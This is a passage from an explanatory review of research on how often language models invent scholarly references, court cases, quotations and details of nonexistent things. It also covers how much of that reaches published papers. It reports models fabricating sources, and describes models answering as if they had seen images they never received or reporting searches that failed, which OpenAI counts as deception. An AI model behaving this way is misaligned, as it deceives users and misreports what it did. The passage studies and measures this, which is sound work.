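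Naser's 11.4% for GPT-5-mini therefore mostly measures copying from a list, and is weak evidence of how often the model invents references without one. Naser suggests that OpenAI may have trained the GPT-5 models to cite only when they are confident. That could explain the low count, but so could empty or cut-off answers.

The Haiku comparison is less vulnerable to this problem. Haiku 4.5 gave fewer references than Haiku 3.5, so references picked from lists make up a larger share of its total. That should have lowered its fabrication rate, but the rate was still higher than Haiku 3.5's.

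### The same models in both tests

DeepSeek V3.1 and Llama 4 Maverick appear in both *GhostCite* and Naser's study.

| Model | *GhostCite*, all runs | *GhostCite*, without search | Naser, strict | Naser, looser cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 14.2% | 14.7% | 28.9% | 14.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 45.8% | 44.2% | 33.5% | 11.8% |

DeepSeek's rate is about 15 points higher in Naser's study than in *GhostCite*, while Llama's is about 12 points lower, so neither test is simply harsher than the other. *GhostCite*'s use of search doesn't explain the differences, since leaving out the runs that used search changes neither rate by more than two points.

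Different scoring methods could explain the gap between DeepSeek's rates in the two studies. *GhostCite* compares only titles, while Naser also scores authors and years. With Naser's looser cut-off, DeepSeek's rate falls to 14.0%, almost the same as in *GhostCite*, but Llama's falls to 11.8%, even further from its *GhostCite* rate.

Llama's gap must therefore come mostly from the task. The supplied lists explain some of the gap. If about 3,030 of Llama's references were picked from those lists, and all of them passed, its fabrication rate from memory would be about 19% under the looser cut-off. That is still less than half of the 44.2% that *GhostCite* reported for Llama without search.

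The rest may come from differences in subjects and instructions. *GhostCite* covers 40 branches of computer science, some of them obscure, while Naser's topics include much of biomedicine, climate science and engineering. Naser's prompt asked for at least eight papers and told the model to cite only those it was confident existed. *GhostCite* required an exact number, always at least ten. A model that knows the most famous papers on a subject and little else would do much better with Naser's prompt. However, asking for 30 references instead of 10 had no consistent effect in *GhostCite*, which counts against this explanation.

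Topaz and colleagues also tested both models, on biomedical papers. DeepSeek V3.1 gave a real paper with a working identifier in 45.4% of its answers, and Llama 4 Maverick did so in 36.5%. DeepSeek therefore does better in all three studies under their main rules, but its lead ranges from 5 percentage points to more than 30. Naser has published the references and the *GhostCite* program is open source, so other researchers could at least find out how much of the disagreement is due to scoring.

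### Differences between fields

In both benchmarks, the rate of invented references was lowest in language processing, the branch of computer science that produced these models. In Naser's study, the rate was 26.6% for language processing and AI, 39.4% for biomedicine, 41.8% for climate and environmental science and 50.1% for structural engineering. Naser attributes the differences to models having been trained on more of the literature in some fields than in others. AI researchers post most of their papers online for free, while structural engineers publish mainly in subscription journals.

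The range in *GhostCite* is wider, even though every field belongs to computer science.

| Highest rates | | Lowest rates | |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital libraries | 80.2% | Computation and language | 28.8% |
| Other computer science | 75.4% | Social and information networks | 29.3% |
| Networking and internet architecture | 73.4% | Data structures and algorithms | 29.8% |
| Emerging technologies | 69.4% | General literature | 31.5% |

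These figures are averages over all 13 models, and a model with a low overall rate can still have a high rate in a particular field. Claude Sonnet 4 invented 21.8% of its references overall but 97.2% of those on digital libraries. DeepSeek V3.1's rate ranged from 2.6% in computer vision to 52.5% in the "other" category.

The choice of example paper probably affected these figures. In computer graphics, the real paper that models cited most often was the one that introduced NeRF, a famous method for building 3D scenes from photographs. In networking, it was "Green Traffic Engineering for Satellite Networks Using Segment Routing Flexible Algorithm", a much less famous paper that may well have been the example in the prompt. Finding work related to a narrow paper is harder than finding work related to a famous one, so some of the difference between fields may come from the examples. In artificial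 intelligence, all of Grok 4 Fast's references were invalid, and the researchers found that it had assembled most of them from pieces of the example papers.

### Models released in 2026

Topaz and colleagues tested 26 models released between March 2023 and May 2026. They removed one reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked the models to supply it. Of the 24,518 responses, 55.4% were fabricated. The five models that came out in 2026 did better, fabricating 35.3% of the time and getting every checked field right 31.8% of the time.

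The task was demanding because the references that the researchers removed from 50 of the 69 passages were themselves fabricated. There may have been no real paper that fitted those passages, but the prompt implied that one existed. A model could still avoid fabrication by naming any real paper, since the researchers didn't judge whether the paper supported the passage.

Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate, 10.2%, but it declined to answer 52.1% of the time. Of the references it did give, 21.3% were fabricated. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model that rarely declined, fabricated 13.0%. Claude Opus 4.6 most often got every field right, in 54.6% of its responses, followed by GPT-5.5 with 48.1%.

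GPT-5.5 appears to do better on an easier task. In *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5*, Mobini, Algaba and Ginis (2026) gave the model the title, abstract and other details of 1,000 published papers and asked for 20 relevant references for each, without web search. They ran every request twice, first with low reasoning effort (how much computation the model uses before it answers) and then with high.

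| Result of the check | Low effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|
| Verified | 78.3% | 84.8% |
| Possible match | 9.4% | 8.5% |
| Unresolved | 12.4% | 6.8% |

Even if GPT-5.5 had invented every reference that the program couldn't fully verify, its fabrication rate would have been about 22% at low effort and 15% at high effort. The rate was lower at high effort in every field, by 2 to 12 percentage points. But the papers came from leading journals between 1999 and 2021, and the model could choose the best-known works on each subject. It supplied 39,986 of the 40,000 references requested.

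None of these tests includes the newest models, such as Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Argon. *NitiBench+* (2026) does, but it covers Thai law rather than scholarly references. When models answered legal questions from memory, Fable 5.2 cited a nonexistent section of a statute once in 4,940 citations and Gemini 4 Argon once in 3,692. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Terra did so 0.2% of the time, while some small models exceeded 20%.

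Those results are encouraging, but they don't measure how often models invent scholarly references. A wrong guess at a paper's title almost never matches the title of another paper, but a wrong guess at a statute will often name a section that exists, because a country has a limited number of statutes and the sections of each are numbered in order.

### Fabricated references in published papers

Only a small fraction of the references in published papers are fabricated, though estimates of that fraction differ widely. Zhao and colleagues infer it from the rise in unmatched references since late 2022, without judging individual references. By August 2025, that rise equaled 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, a preprint server for biology, 0.27% in PubMed Central, and 0.39% on arXiv, which covers physics, mathematics and computer science. It was 1.91% on SSRN, which covers social science and law.

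The excess is spread over many papers. Papers with a few unmatched references became much more common, while papers with at least half of their references unmatched became only slightly more common. This suggests that most of the authors added some unchecked references to otherwise genuine lists rather than generating whole bibliographies.

Topaz and colleagues audited published papers in "Fabricated citations: an audit across 2·5 million biomedical papers" (*The Lancet*, May 2026). They checked 97.1 million references in PubMed Central papers from January 2023 to February 2026 and found 4,046 fabricated ones, in 2,810 papers, according to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026). The share of papers with a fabricated reference rose from about one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 by early 2026. In one surgical paper,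 18 of 30 references were fabricated. Publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers by the time of the audit, according to the University of Eastern Finland, where one of the researchers works.

The two audits' figures for PubMed Central differ widely. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 8,140 nonexistent references entered it in August 2025, twice as many as the *Lancet* audit found in more than three years. The share of references that were nonexistent in their estimate for that month is about twenty times the *Lancet* audit's share for the end of 2025.

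Much of the difference probably comes from what the *Lancet* audit left out. According to HealthDay's *Audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers* (2026), it covered only references with a PMID, which excluded 23% of the total. A reference to a paper that doesn't exist has no PMID of its own, so the audit could catch it only if it carried another paper's number. Practical Neurology adds that the researchers estimated how many of the flagged references were really fabricated (91%, according to CIDRAP), but not how many fabricated references the system missed. The *Lancet* figure is therefore best read as a minimum. The estimate by Zhao and colleagues could be too high if something other than language models also made references harder to match after 2022, and it relies on a 10% sample of recent PubMed Central papers.

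*GhostCite* checked references from 56,381 papers published at eight conferences on AI and computer security. At least one reference was invalid in 604 of those papers (1.07%). Of these, 486 (0.86% of all the papers) had at least one untraceable reference, and the rest had only errors such as a wrong title. The share of papers with an invalid reference averaged 0.89% from 2020 to 2024 and rose to 1.61% in 2025. The rate was already close to 0.9% before ChatGPT, so people must have made many of these errors without it.

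| Audit | Share of references | Share of papers with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, August 2025 | 0.21% to 1.91%, depending on the collection | Up by 2 to 23 points since 2020 |
| *The Lancet*, 2023 to early 2026 | 0.004% | 0.11% |
| *GhostCite*, 2020 to 2025 | 0.03% | 1.07% |

### Why the published shares are so much lower

A test counts only references that a model wrote. An audit counts every reference in a paper, and authors find most of those in other ways. The share of published references that a model invented is roughly the product of three quantities:

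published share ≈ *m* × *f* × *s*

The share of published references that a model invented is *m* × *f* × *s*, where *m* is the share of references that authors first got from a model, *f* is the fraction of those that the model invented, and *s* is the fraction of invented references that survive checking. If authors get 2% of their references from a model, 30% of those are invented, and half of the invented ones survive, the published share is 0.02 × 0.30 × 0.50, or 0.3%. This is close to what Zhao and colleagues found in PubMed Central. These inputs are only illustrative, but they show that a high rate in tests is compatible with a very low rate in print.

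Some evidence suggests that *m* is small. In the *GhostCite* survey of 94 researchers, nearly all of those who used AI tools used them to polish their writing. When preparing references, 73% relied mainly on Google Scholar's "cite" button. Still, 17% of the AI users admitted to citing AI-suggested papers without reading them. Authors can also use tools that search for sources, which changes *f*.

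Authors probably remove many fabricated references themselves when they try to find the papers, so Zhao and colleagues regard the rates from tests as upper bounds. Later checks catch far fewer. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of the nonexistent references in arXiv submissions get past its moderators. They also checked the published journal versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references and found that 85.3% of the nonexistent references remained.

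Audits also miss some fabrications. Zhao and colleagues and *GhostCite* both looked for titles that don't exist, so they would miss a reference that pairs a real title with invented authors.

Fabricated references can become more common in published papers even while models improve, if authors take more of their references from models. Zhao and colleagues found that the steepest growth began in mid-2024, well after GPT-4 had replaced GPT-3.5 as OpenAI's best model. They suggest that newer AI research assistants that search the web and add citations automatically may be the cause.

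## Invented court cases and facts about things that do not exist

Chat models also invent other kinds of evidence. A model may cite a made-up court case with a docket number, give a made-up statistic to one decimal place, describe a conference that never took place, or summarise a file it never received. Like fabricated references, these claims are specific and look right, and they take much longer to check than to write.

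Invented facts are often harder to check than references, because a title search usually shows whether a reference exists. A citation to a US court case allows a similar test, because it gives the volume and page where the opinion begins. But no index lists every statistic or every conference, so a search that finds nothing may only mean that the thing is obscure. Researchers get round this by asking about things whose details they already have on record, or about things they made up themselves.

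### Questions about court cases

In *Large Legal Fictions*, Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) put 14 types of question about real US federal cases to four models from 2023: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and a small version of Meta's Llama 2. They sampled 5,000 cases each from the Supreme Court, the courts of appeals below it, and the district courts, where most federal cases begin. All four models answered closed-book, whereas commercial legal research tools search case law first.

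| Difficulty | What the model had to supply |
|---|---|
| Low | Whether the case exists; which court decided it; its citation; who wrote the opinion |
| Moderate | Whether the court affirmed or reversed the lower court; a quotation from the opinion; a case that it cites; the year a later case overruled it |
| High | Whether two cases agree; the facts; how the case reached the court; what happened to it afterwards; the main legal question; the central holding (the rule it established) |

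The researchers checked answers to the low and moderate questions, and to the question of whether two cases agree, against databases of case details. No database held the answers to the other five types, so the researchers asked each of those questions twice, with settings that let the model's answer vary, and had GPT-4 judge whether the two answers contradicted each other. If they did, at least one was false. A model that repeated a mistake would pass, so these rates are minimums. On a sample of 100, GPT-4 agreed with two human coders about as well as they agreed with each other.

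On the questions with recorded answers, GPT-4 answered falsely 58% of the time and Llama 2 88%. These are some of GPT-4's rates.

| Question | Supreme Court | Courts of appeals | District courts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which court decided the case? | 0% | 49% | 83% |
| Who wrote the opinion? | 80% | 96% | 92% |
| Did the court affirm or reverse? | 45% | 50% | not asked |
| Name a case that the opinion cites | 83% | 96% | 93% |
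| What is the central holding? | at least 60% | at least 83% | at least 77% |

GPT-4 barely did better than chance on "affirm or reverse", since flipping a coin would be wrong half the time. Its perfect score in the first row means little, because the question included the citation, and Supreme Court citations name a series of volumes that contains only that court's decisions. Thirteen courts share the appeals series, and 94 share the district series.

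Across all four models, error rates were lowest for the Supreme Court and highest for the district courts. Among Supreme Court cases, three of the models made far fewer errors on the most prominent tenth. The same is true of scholarly references, where models recall famous works best. The models also credited too many opinions to certain judges, and Llama 2 did this most with Joseph Story.

Most of these figures come from prompts that began with three example questions and their correct answers. Dahl and colleagues write that the examples made little difference overall, but the effect was large when the researchers asked for a quotation. GPT-4 gave a false quotation for 0.1% of appeals court cases without the examples, because it nearly always declined, and for 64% with them. GPT-3.5 went from 0% to 100%. The examples added no information about the case in question, but the models stopped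 declining once they were shown that a quotation was the expected kind of answer.

Refusals can also hide how limited a model's knowledge is, as with GPT-4 when the researchers gave it a case's name and asked for the citation, with no examples in the prompt.

| GPT-4's answer | Supreme Court | Courts of appeals | District courts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 62.1% | 72.7% | 61.0% |
| Declined | 9.5% | 25.3% | 38.6% |
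| Right (the remainder) | 28.4% | 2.0% | 0.4% |

When GPT-4 gave a citation for a district court case, it was wrong about 99% of the time. It still seems about as reliable on district court cases as on Supreme Court cases, because the study counts declining to answer as not hallucinating.

Every case in the main test was real, so a model could do well on the existence question by always answering yes. Dahl and colleagues therefore invented some cases, such as "SolarFlare Technologies v. Armstrong, 656 F.3d 262". GPT-3.5 accepted between 66% and 97% of the invented cases, depending on the court, while GPT-4 accepted at most 7% and Llama 2 none. Without examples in the prompt, GPT-4 accepted about 80% of the real cases and Llama 2 between 70% and 84%, so both could usually tell real from fake, although names like SolarFlare may have made that easy. With examples in the prompt, Llama 2 denied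 that any of the real cases existed. The researchers attribute both models' low acceptance of invented cases to a tendency to deny that any case exists, but the results without examples suggest otherwise.

### Made-up terms and events

Any description of a nonexistent thing is false, so checking a model's description of one doesn't require a database of correct answers. In *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) used this idea to build a test from 62,411 nonexistent terms and names.

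Their program makes a term by replacing half the words of a real one. For example, "nuclear chemistry" becomes "entermolecule chemistry", where "entermolecule" is a blend of "enteric" and "macromolecule". The program makes the name of an event, a place or a creative work by joining a common pattern to a rarer phrase. For example, it joins "Methods in", which occurs in many conference names, to "Intelligent Human" to make "Methods in Intelligent Human".

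Some of these combinations exist, so the program searches for each one in a collection of 3.4 billion documents and discards any that appears even once. This removed 28% of the candidates. A later web search still flagged 4.6% of the checked items as existing, but removing them didn't change the findings.

The researchers then asked models whether each thing existed, what it was, when it dated from and where it was. Gemini 2.5 Flash classified each response by whether the model declined to answer or expressed enough doubt. The hallucination rate is the share of responses in which the model did neither. The next table gives the rates for a sample of about 1,000 invented names.

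| Model | Does it exist? | What is it? | When? | Where? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7% | 8% | 1% | 4% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 4% | 10% | 10% | 16% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 8% | 24% | 33% | 43% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 9% | 31% | 14% | 28% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14% | 38% | 26% | 34% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, low reasoning effort | 5% | 62% | 56% | 80% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48% | 86% | 77% | 85% |

OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS rarely said that an invented thing existed when asked directly, but when asked for its location, the model gave one 80% of the time. Asking where the "Dock Hill miners' strike" took place assumes that it happened, much as asking for a claim's sources assumes that it has some.

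The "what is it?" rates need some caution, particularly for terms. Someone who knows what "urodynamic" and "carotid stenosis" mean could reasonably guess the meaning of "urodynamic carotid stenosis", and the judge may count a model's guess as a hallucination if the model doesn't make clear that it is guessing. Dates and places are better evidence, because no one can sensibly work out when or where an imaginary event happened.

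Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3 8B declined most often. They also declined more often than most models when asked about common, real things, so part of their success is general caution. Larger models weren't reliably better. Qwen 3 improved up to 14 billion parameters (the weights that training adjusts) but got worse at 32 billion, and the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama gave a location for 36% of the invented names, compared with 4% for the 8-billion one. Extra training in a subject had mixed results. SaulLM, a version of Mistral trained on legal text, described 90% of invented legal terms as real, compared with 64% for the original Mistral. MedGemma, a medical version of Gemma, did so for 47% of invented medical terms, compared with 90% for the original Gemma.

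Even an answer that declines the question may contain invented facts. Jung and Gonen read 64 such answers and found false information in 11 of them. In one example they give of invented content, Qwen 3 8B correctly doubted that there had been a "Delta Air train crash", but then described a 2017 incident in which a train derailment grounded a Delta plane.

The results for invented topics, such as entermolecule chemistry, seem to carry over to real but obscure ones. Across 64 combinations of model, question and subject, the rate at which models declined to answer about invented items correlated strongly with the rate for rare real items (0.78) and only weakly with the rate for common ones (0.31).

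### What AA-Omniscience calls a hallucination rate

Invented items can't show how often a model is right. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced a test that measures both knowledge and guessing, using 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. They work at Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. Its published "hallucination rate" is easy to misread, because the denominator leaves out every correct answer:

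hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + declined)

Suppose a model answers 68.4% of questions correctly and has a hallucination rate of 70%. The hallucination rate is the share of the remaining 31.6% that it answered wrongly, so it gave wrong answers to about 22% of all questions (0.316 × 0.70 ≈ 0.22).

The main score in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) is the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered wrongly, with no penalty for declining to answer. In the current results, Claude Fable 5.2 ranks first at its highest setting, with 79% correct and a score of 67, which implies that it answered about 12% of questions wrongly. Its hallucination rate, which is its wrong answers as a share of the 21% of questions it did not answer correctly, must therefore be about 57%.

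Two Gemini 4 models, Carbon and Argon, have the lowest hallucination rates, at 4%. LFM3-1.7B is third, at 8%. With only 1.7 billion parameters, it can't have memorised many specialised facts, so it presumably declines most of the questions. The next table compares the two models above with an imaginary cautious one, assuming that none of them gives partly right answers.

| Model | Right | Hallucination rate | Wrong, out of all questions | Wrong, out of those it answered |
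|---|---|---|---|---|
| The worked example | 68.4% | 70% | 22% | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, highest setting | 79% | about 57% | 12% | 13% |
| Imaginary cautious model | 30% | 10% | 7% | 19% |

The cautious model has by far the lowest hallucination rate, but its answers are more likely to be wrong than Fable's. The last column matters most for someone deciding whether to trust an answer.

Other developers calculate the hallucination rate differently. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that o3, its previous reasoning model, got 54% of the questions right on a test called SimpleQA and had a hallucination rate of 46%. The two figures add up to 100%, so OpenAI evidently divided the number of wrong answers by the total number of questions. Under the AA-Omniscience formula, o3's rate would be 100%, since it gave a wrong answer to every question it didn't get right.

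Models have improved greatly on this test. When the benchmark came out in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one. Fable's score of 67 comes from a harder version, released in October 2026 without the questions that had become too easy. Memorised answers don't seem to explain the scores, because 86 models did almost equally well on the published questions and on those the company keeps private.

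### Images the model never received

A model can also describe evidence it should have received but didn't. This can happen when an upload fails or a scanned document contains no readable text, and the software passes on the user's question anyway. OpenAI tested a version of this by deleting all the images from CharXiv, a set of questions about charts from scientific papers, and measuring how often the model answered as if it had seen them.

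According to the GPT-5 card, o3 did so 87% of the time and GPT-5 only 9%. OpenAI had trained GPT-5 on tasks that were partly or wholly impossible, including requests with important content removed, and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't complete them. The test closely resembles that training, so the 9% may not hold for other kinds of missing evidence.

The improvement didn't last. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published four months later, gives two rates for each of the next models. The strict questions required a particular form of answer, such as only a whole number.

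| Model | Strict format | Lenient format |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 34.3% | 34.1% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 88.8% | 54.0% |

OpenAI explains that GPT-5.2 prioritized following the format over reporting that it couldn't answer. A model told to output only a whole number can't report a missing image without breaking the rule, just as the *GhostCite* prompts left no acceptable way to return an empty list of references. The format can't be the whole explanation, though, because GPT-5.2 still answered more than half the time when the format was lenient, well above GPT-5.1's rate. The 9% for GPT-5 may not be comparable with these figures, because the later card doesn't report GPT-5's results on the two sets of questions.

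In ordinary ChatGPT traffic, by contrast, OpenAI estimates that the rate of deception fell from 7.7% with GPT-5.1 to 1.6% with GPT-5.2. It defines deception broadly, to include inventing facts or citations and misreporting what a search tool returned. The missing-image rates therefore describe an unusual situation, not how often users meet the problem. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), which covers a later model, measures deception on conversations that resemble real traffic and includes no missing-image figure in its baseline safety tests.

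A model can correctly answer a question about an image it hasn't been given. The Decoder describes an experiment in which GPT-5.1 answered visual questions without the images. It scored higher when nothing indicated that an image was missing than when the researchers told it to guess. A model can evidently infer much of the answer from a question's wording, so a correct answer doesn't prove that it saw the image.

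OpenAI ran a similar test that is more directly relevant to sources, in which models had to answer questions that required a web search, but every search returned an error. In the GPT-5 card, o3 behaved deceptively in 61% of these cases and GPT-5 in 11%. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 both did so in about 9%, so the worsening seen with missing images did not occur with failed searches.

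## The effect of asking for sources at all

The simplest way to pressure a model for sources is to follow the question with a sentence asking for citations. To measure the effect, Naboulsi put 900 questions to twelve open-weight models with and without that sentence. Before querying any of them, Naboulsi publicly registered the analysis plan and predictions, one of which was that a request for citations would raise fabrication more in post-trained models than in base models.

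### The questions and the prompts

The questions cover science, US federal case law and medicine, with 300 on each. A third of them are about well-known works, a third are about obscure works, and a third are about works that don't exist.

| Questions about | Science | Law | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known works | Half with at least 10,000 citations, half with 1,000 to 5,000 | Supreme Court rulings cited at least 100 times and appeals court rulings cited at least 50 times | Mostly reviews by Cochrane, which summarises medical evidence, with at least 50 citations |
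| Obscure works | 2 to 49 citations | District court rulings cited 2 to 49 times | 2 to 49 citations |
| Nonexistent works | Invented by Naboulsi | Invented by Naboulsi | Invented by Naboulsi |

All the real works date from before 2023, so they could have been in every model's training data. Naboulsi discarded any invented work whose title nearly matched a record in one of four databases, or whose meaning was too close to that of a real paper. In a trial, the check on meaning rejected all 30 pairs of near-duplicates, but also three of six pairs of papers that were related but different, so it is more likely to reject too many works than too few.

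The twelve models Naboulsi tested are three base models and three versions of each, taken from successive stages of post-training. The base models are Meta's Llama 3.1 in two sizes (8 and 70 billion parameters) and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo 2 (13 billion). All twelve answered closed-book.

Each model answered every question once under each of four prompts, which gives 12 × 900 × 4 = 43,200 answers. The neutral prompt was the question alone. The citation prompt added a request for "at least two academic citations supporting your claim", in a standard format. The length prompt asked for at least three detailed paragraphs and didn't mention sources. The last prompt allowed the model to express uncertainty.

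### What the request did

Naboulsi again reports rates per answer, so an answer that cites nothing counts as free of fabrication. The table gives the estimates under two scoring methods.

| Models | Scoring | Neutral prompt | Citation prompt | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post-trained | Corrected | 34.2% | 73.7% | +39.5 |
| Post-trained | As registered | 31.7% | 57.2% | +25.5 |
| Base | Corrected | 9.0% | 0.8% | −8.3 |
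| Base | As registered | 8.7% | 0.7% | −8.0 |

The request more than doubled the rate in post-trained models under the corrected scoring, and nearly eliminated fabrication in base models. Naboulsi's prediction concerned the difference between the two changes:

(73.70 − 34.18) − (0.77 − 9.04) ≈ 47.8 percentage points

Naboulsi had set 10 points in advance as the smallest difference that would count. The difference was well above that in each subject, at 48.5 points for science, 48.9 for medicine and 42.5 for law. The analysis leaves out 355 answers that cited only unresolved references, but treating them all as fabricated changes the overall difference by less than a point.

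These percentages come from a regression that allows for some models and questions being more prone to fabrication than others. The plain counts show a smaller rise in post-trained models, from 39.5% of answers to 68.9%, and a larger fall in base models, from 15.8% to 2.5%. The plain counts are the better guide to how many answers contained a fabrication.

The choice of scoring matters more. Unlike the registered figures, the corrected figures include Naboulsi's re-check of references that the databases had marked as real. The correction affected the citation prompt most, because its answers contained the most references that the databases had, or may have, wrongly accepted. The verdict could have changed for 26% of the answers that cited something under that prompt, compared with 15% under the length prompt.

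The registered scoring therefore misses some fabrications. But the correction may overcount them, since all 1,458 answers it changed went from clean to fabricated, and about a fifth of the searching model's "fabricated" verdicts were wrong in the hand check. The true rise in post-trained models is probably between 25 and 40 points.

### Why the base models improved

The fall in base models occurred mostly because they stopped citing, so it isn't evidence of restraint. Text that begins with a question and formatting instructions doesn't have to continue with an answer, and Naboulsi notes that base models often repeated the prompt. Across all four prompts, they cited something in 5% to 21% of their answers, compared with 55% to 84% for the post-trained versions.

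Forcing a base model to cite removes its apparent advantage. When Chen and colleagues required Qwen3-30B to give five references at a time, the base version got 5.0% of them entirely right and the assistant version got 6.8%.

Naboulsi later added three models from the registered list, which originally named 23: Meta's Llama 3.1 70B assistant and the base and assistant versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. With fifteen models, the result for post-trained models hardly changed. Their rate rose from 35.2% to 74.9% when they were asked for sources, or from 32.1% to 58.6% under the registered scoring. The average for base models, however, now barely fell, from 11.9% to 10.1%, because one of the four changed in the opposite direction from the others. These are the plain counts for each.

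| Base model | Neutral prompt | Citation prompt |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 13B | 7.4% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.0% | 7.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 23.0% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 47.8% | 71.7% |

Naboulsi doesn't know why Qwen2.5-72B behaved like a post-trained model, but its training text may be the reason. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5 base models readily answer questions as a chat model would, even without the formatting that normally marks a conversation. The paper suggests that the mathematical versions may have trained on questions joined to their answers. If Qwen2.5-72B did too, it had learned to respond to requests before any official post-training.

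That would fit the other results, in which asking for sources raises fabrication in models that try to supply them, regardless of the developer's label. It also means that the low rates of the other three base models are little evidence of whether they can avoid inventing a source.

### Is it only because the answers are longer?

A request for citations might raise fabrication simply by producing longer answers, which have more room for references. Naboulsi included the length prompt to test this. The length prompt raised the estimated rate in post-trained models to 45.5%, about 11 points above the neutral prompt. The citation prompt raised it by another 28 points, or by 12.6 under the registered scoring. With fifteen models, the gaps between the citation and length prompts were almost the same, at 28.1 points and 13.2 under the registered scoring.

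Naboulsi had decided beforehand that a gap of at least 5 points would show that the request had an effect beyond that of length, and even the conservative figure meets that threshold. This figure is an average, though, and the results differ greatly between kinds of question. Naboulsi's published regression coefficients imply the following rates for post-trained models, averaged over the three subjects.

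| Questions about | Neutral prompt | Length prompt | Citation prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known works | 14% | 13% | 63% |
| Obscure works | 31% | 37% | 73% |
| Nonexistent works | 66% | 87% | 83% |

For well-known works, asking for citations raised the fabrication rate by about 50 percentage points, while asking for a longer answer made no difference. For nonexistent works, both requests raised the rate, the length prompt slightly more. In the raw counts, which include the base models, 68.1% of answers about nonexistent works contained a fabrication under the length prompt and 60.8% under the citation prompt.

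The request for citations added the most fabrications where real sources were easiest to find, perhaps because the prompt required at least two references. A model asked about a famous paper can often name that paper correctly, but it may not be able to supply a second real one that fits. When the work in the question doesn't exist, a model writing three detailed paragraphs about it has plenty of opportunity to invent sources even without a request for citations. Naboulsi didn't test a request for a single reference, so the experiment can't separate the effect of asking for sources from the effect of asking for two.

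The legal questions also suggest that the wording mattered. Across all twelve models, the share of legal answers with a fabrication tripled from 17.9% to 53.7%, while the share for science rose only from 38.7% to 48.4%. The prompt asked for "academic citations" with authors, a title and a venue or DOI, a format poorly suited to court rulings, so some models may have invented law review articles. Part of the increase arose because legal answers cited more references than the others under this prompt, and the starting figure was low partly because nobody could verify whether some rulings were real or fabricated.

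### More references, or worse ones?

Asking for citations barely changed how often the twelve models cited something, but it did change how many references they gave. The citation rate was 67.7% under the neutral prompt and 66.6% under the citation prompt, with base models citing less often and post-trained models more often. Naboulsi's totals imply that post-trained models gave between 0.9 and 1.2 references per answer under the neutral prompt, and between 1.7 and 2.0 when asked for at least two.

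Including more references would by itself raise the share of answers that contain a fabrication. Suppose that every neutral answer had one reference, with a 39.5% chance of being fabricated, which matches the plain count. An answer with two such references would contain a fabrication 1 − 0.605² ≈ 63% of the time, not far below the 68.9% that Naboulsi observed. This calculation probably exaggerates the effect of number, since references in the same answer tend to be right or wrong together. But it shows that much of the rise could occur without individual references becoming less reliable.

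The greater number of references can't by itself explain the increase for well-known works. Doubling the number would raise the rate from 14% to about 26%, but the observed rate was 63%. The additional references must have been much less reliable than the ones the models gave without being asked.

Naboulsi tested how much the number of references mattered by adding each answer's reference count to the regression. In the fifteen-model analysis, asking for sources multiplied the odds of a fabrication by a factor 6.75 times as large in post-trained models as in base models. Holding the count fixed reduced this ratio to 2.28, or 1.48 under the registered scoring, so the difference between the two groups shrank considerably but remained.

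These adjusted figures don't fully separate the effect on the number of references from the effect on their quality. The request itself causes the higher count, so holding the count fixed removes part of what the experiment was meant to measure. The distinction matters less to a user who has to check the answer, because a request that produces two references instead of one still leaves more fabricated references to find.

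### When nobody asks

Naser used a control condition to test whether models fabricate references when they are not asked for any. Each of ten models explained the key ideas in each of 101 topics three times. The program detected no references in the 3,030 answers. Naser concludes that fabrication is "induced, not intrinsic" and attributes all of it to the explicit request to cite.

Naser's control told each model not to cite specific papers, authors or references, and the question itself repeated that the model should not provide citations. The result shows that models follow an instruction not to cite very reliably. If the answers are treated as independent, zero in 3,030 means that the true rate is very likely below about one in a thousand. The control doesn't show what models do when nobody mentions sources, so it doesn't necessarily conflict with Naboulsi's finding that post-trained models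 fabricated references in about a third of their answers under a neutral prompt.

The questions differed too. Naser asked for explanations of broad topics, such as the seismic design of steel frames, which a model can give without naming a paper. Naboulsi's questions concerned particular works, and some asked for a citation, so they invited references even when the prompt added nothing. A question about a nonexistent work invites them more strongly because it presupposes that there is something to cite, just as the questions about where invented events took place presupposed that the events had happened.

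Naser also used a stricter program to look for references in the control condition. It counted a reference only if the text had at least two of three features: authors with a year, the name of a journal or conference, and a DOI or a volume with page numbers. The program could have missed informal citations such as "Smith and colleagues (2019)", which has only the first feature, but the instruction not to cite probably kept those rare too.

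In other studies, chat models cited sources without being asked. In *Evaluating a large language model's ability to answer clinicians' requests*, the prompt didn't ask for references, but many answers included academic ones, with some combination of author, journal and year. Pairs of librarians looked up a sample to see whether the works existed.

How often this happens varies by product. *Trust, truth and transparency* put surgical questions to nine chatbots with and without a request for references.

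| Without a request | Chatbots |
|---|---|
| Always gave references | ChatGPT-5 Think, Grok 4 and two versions of Perplexity |
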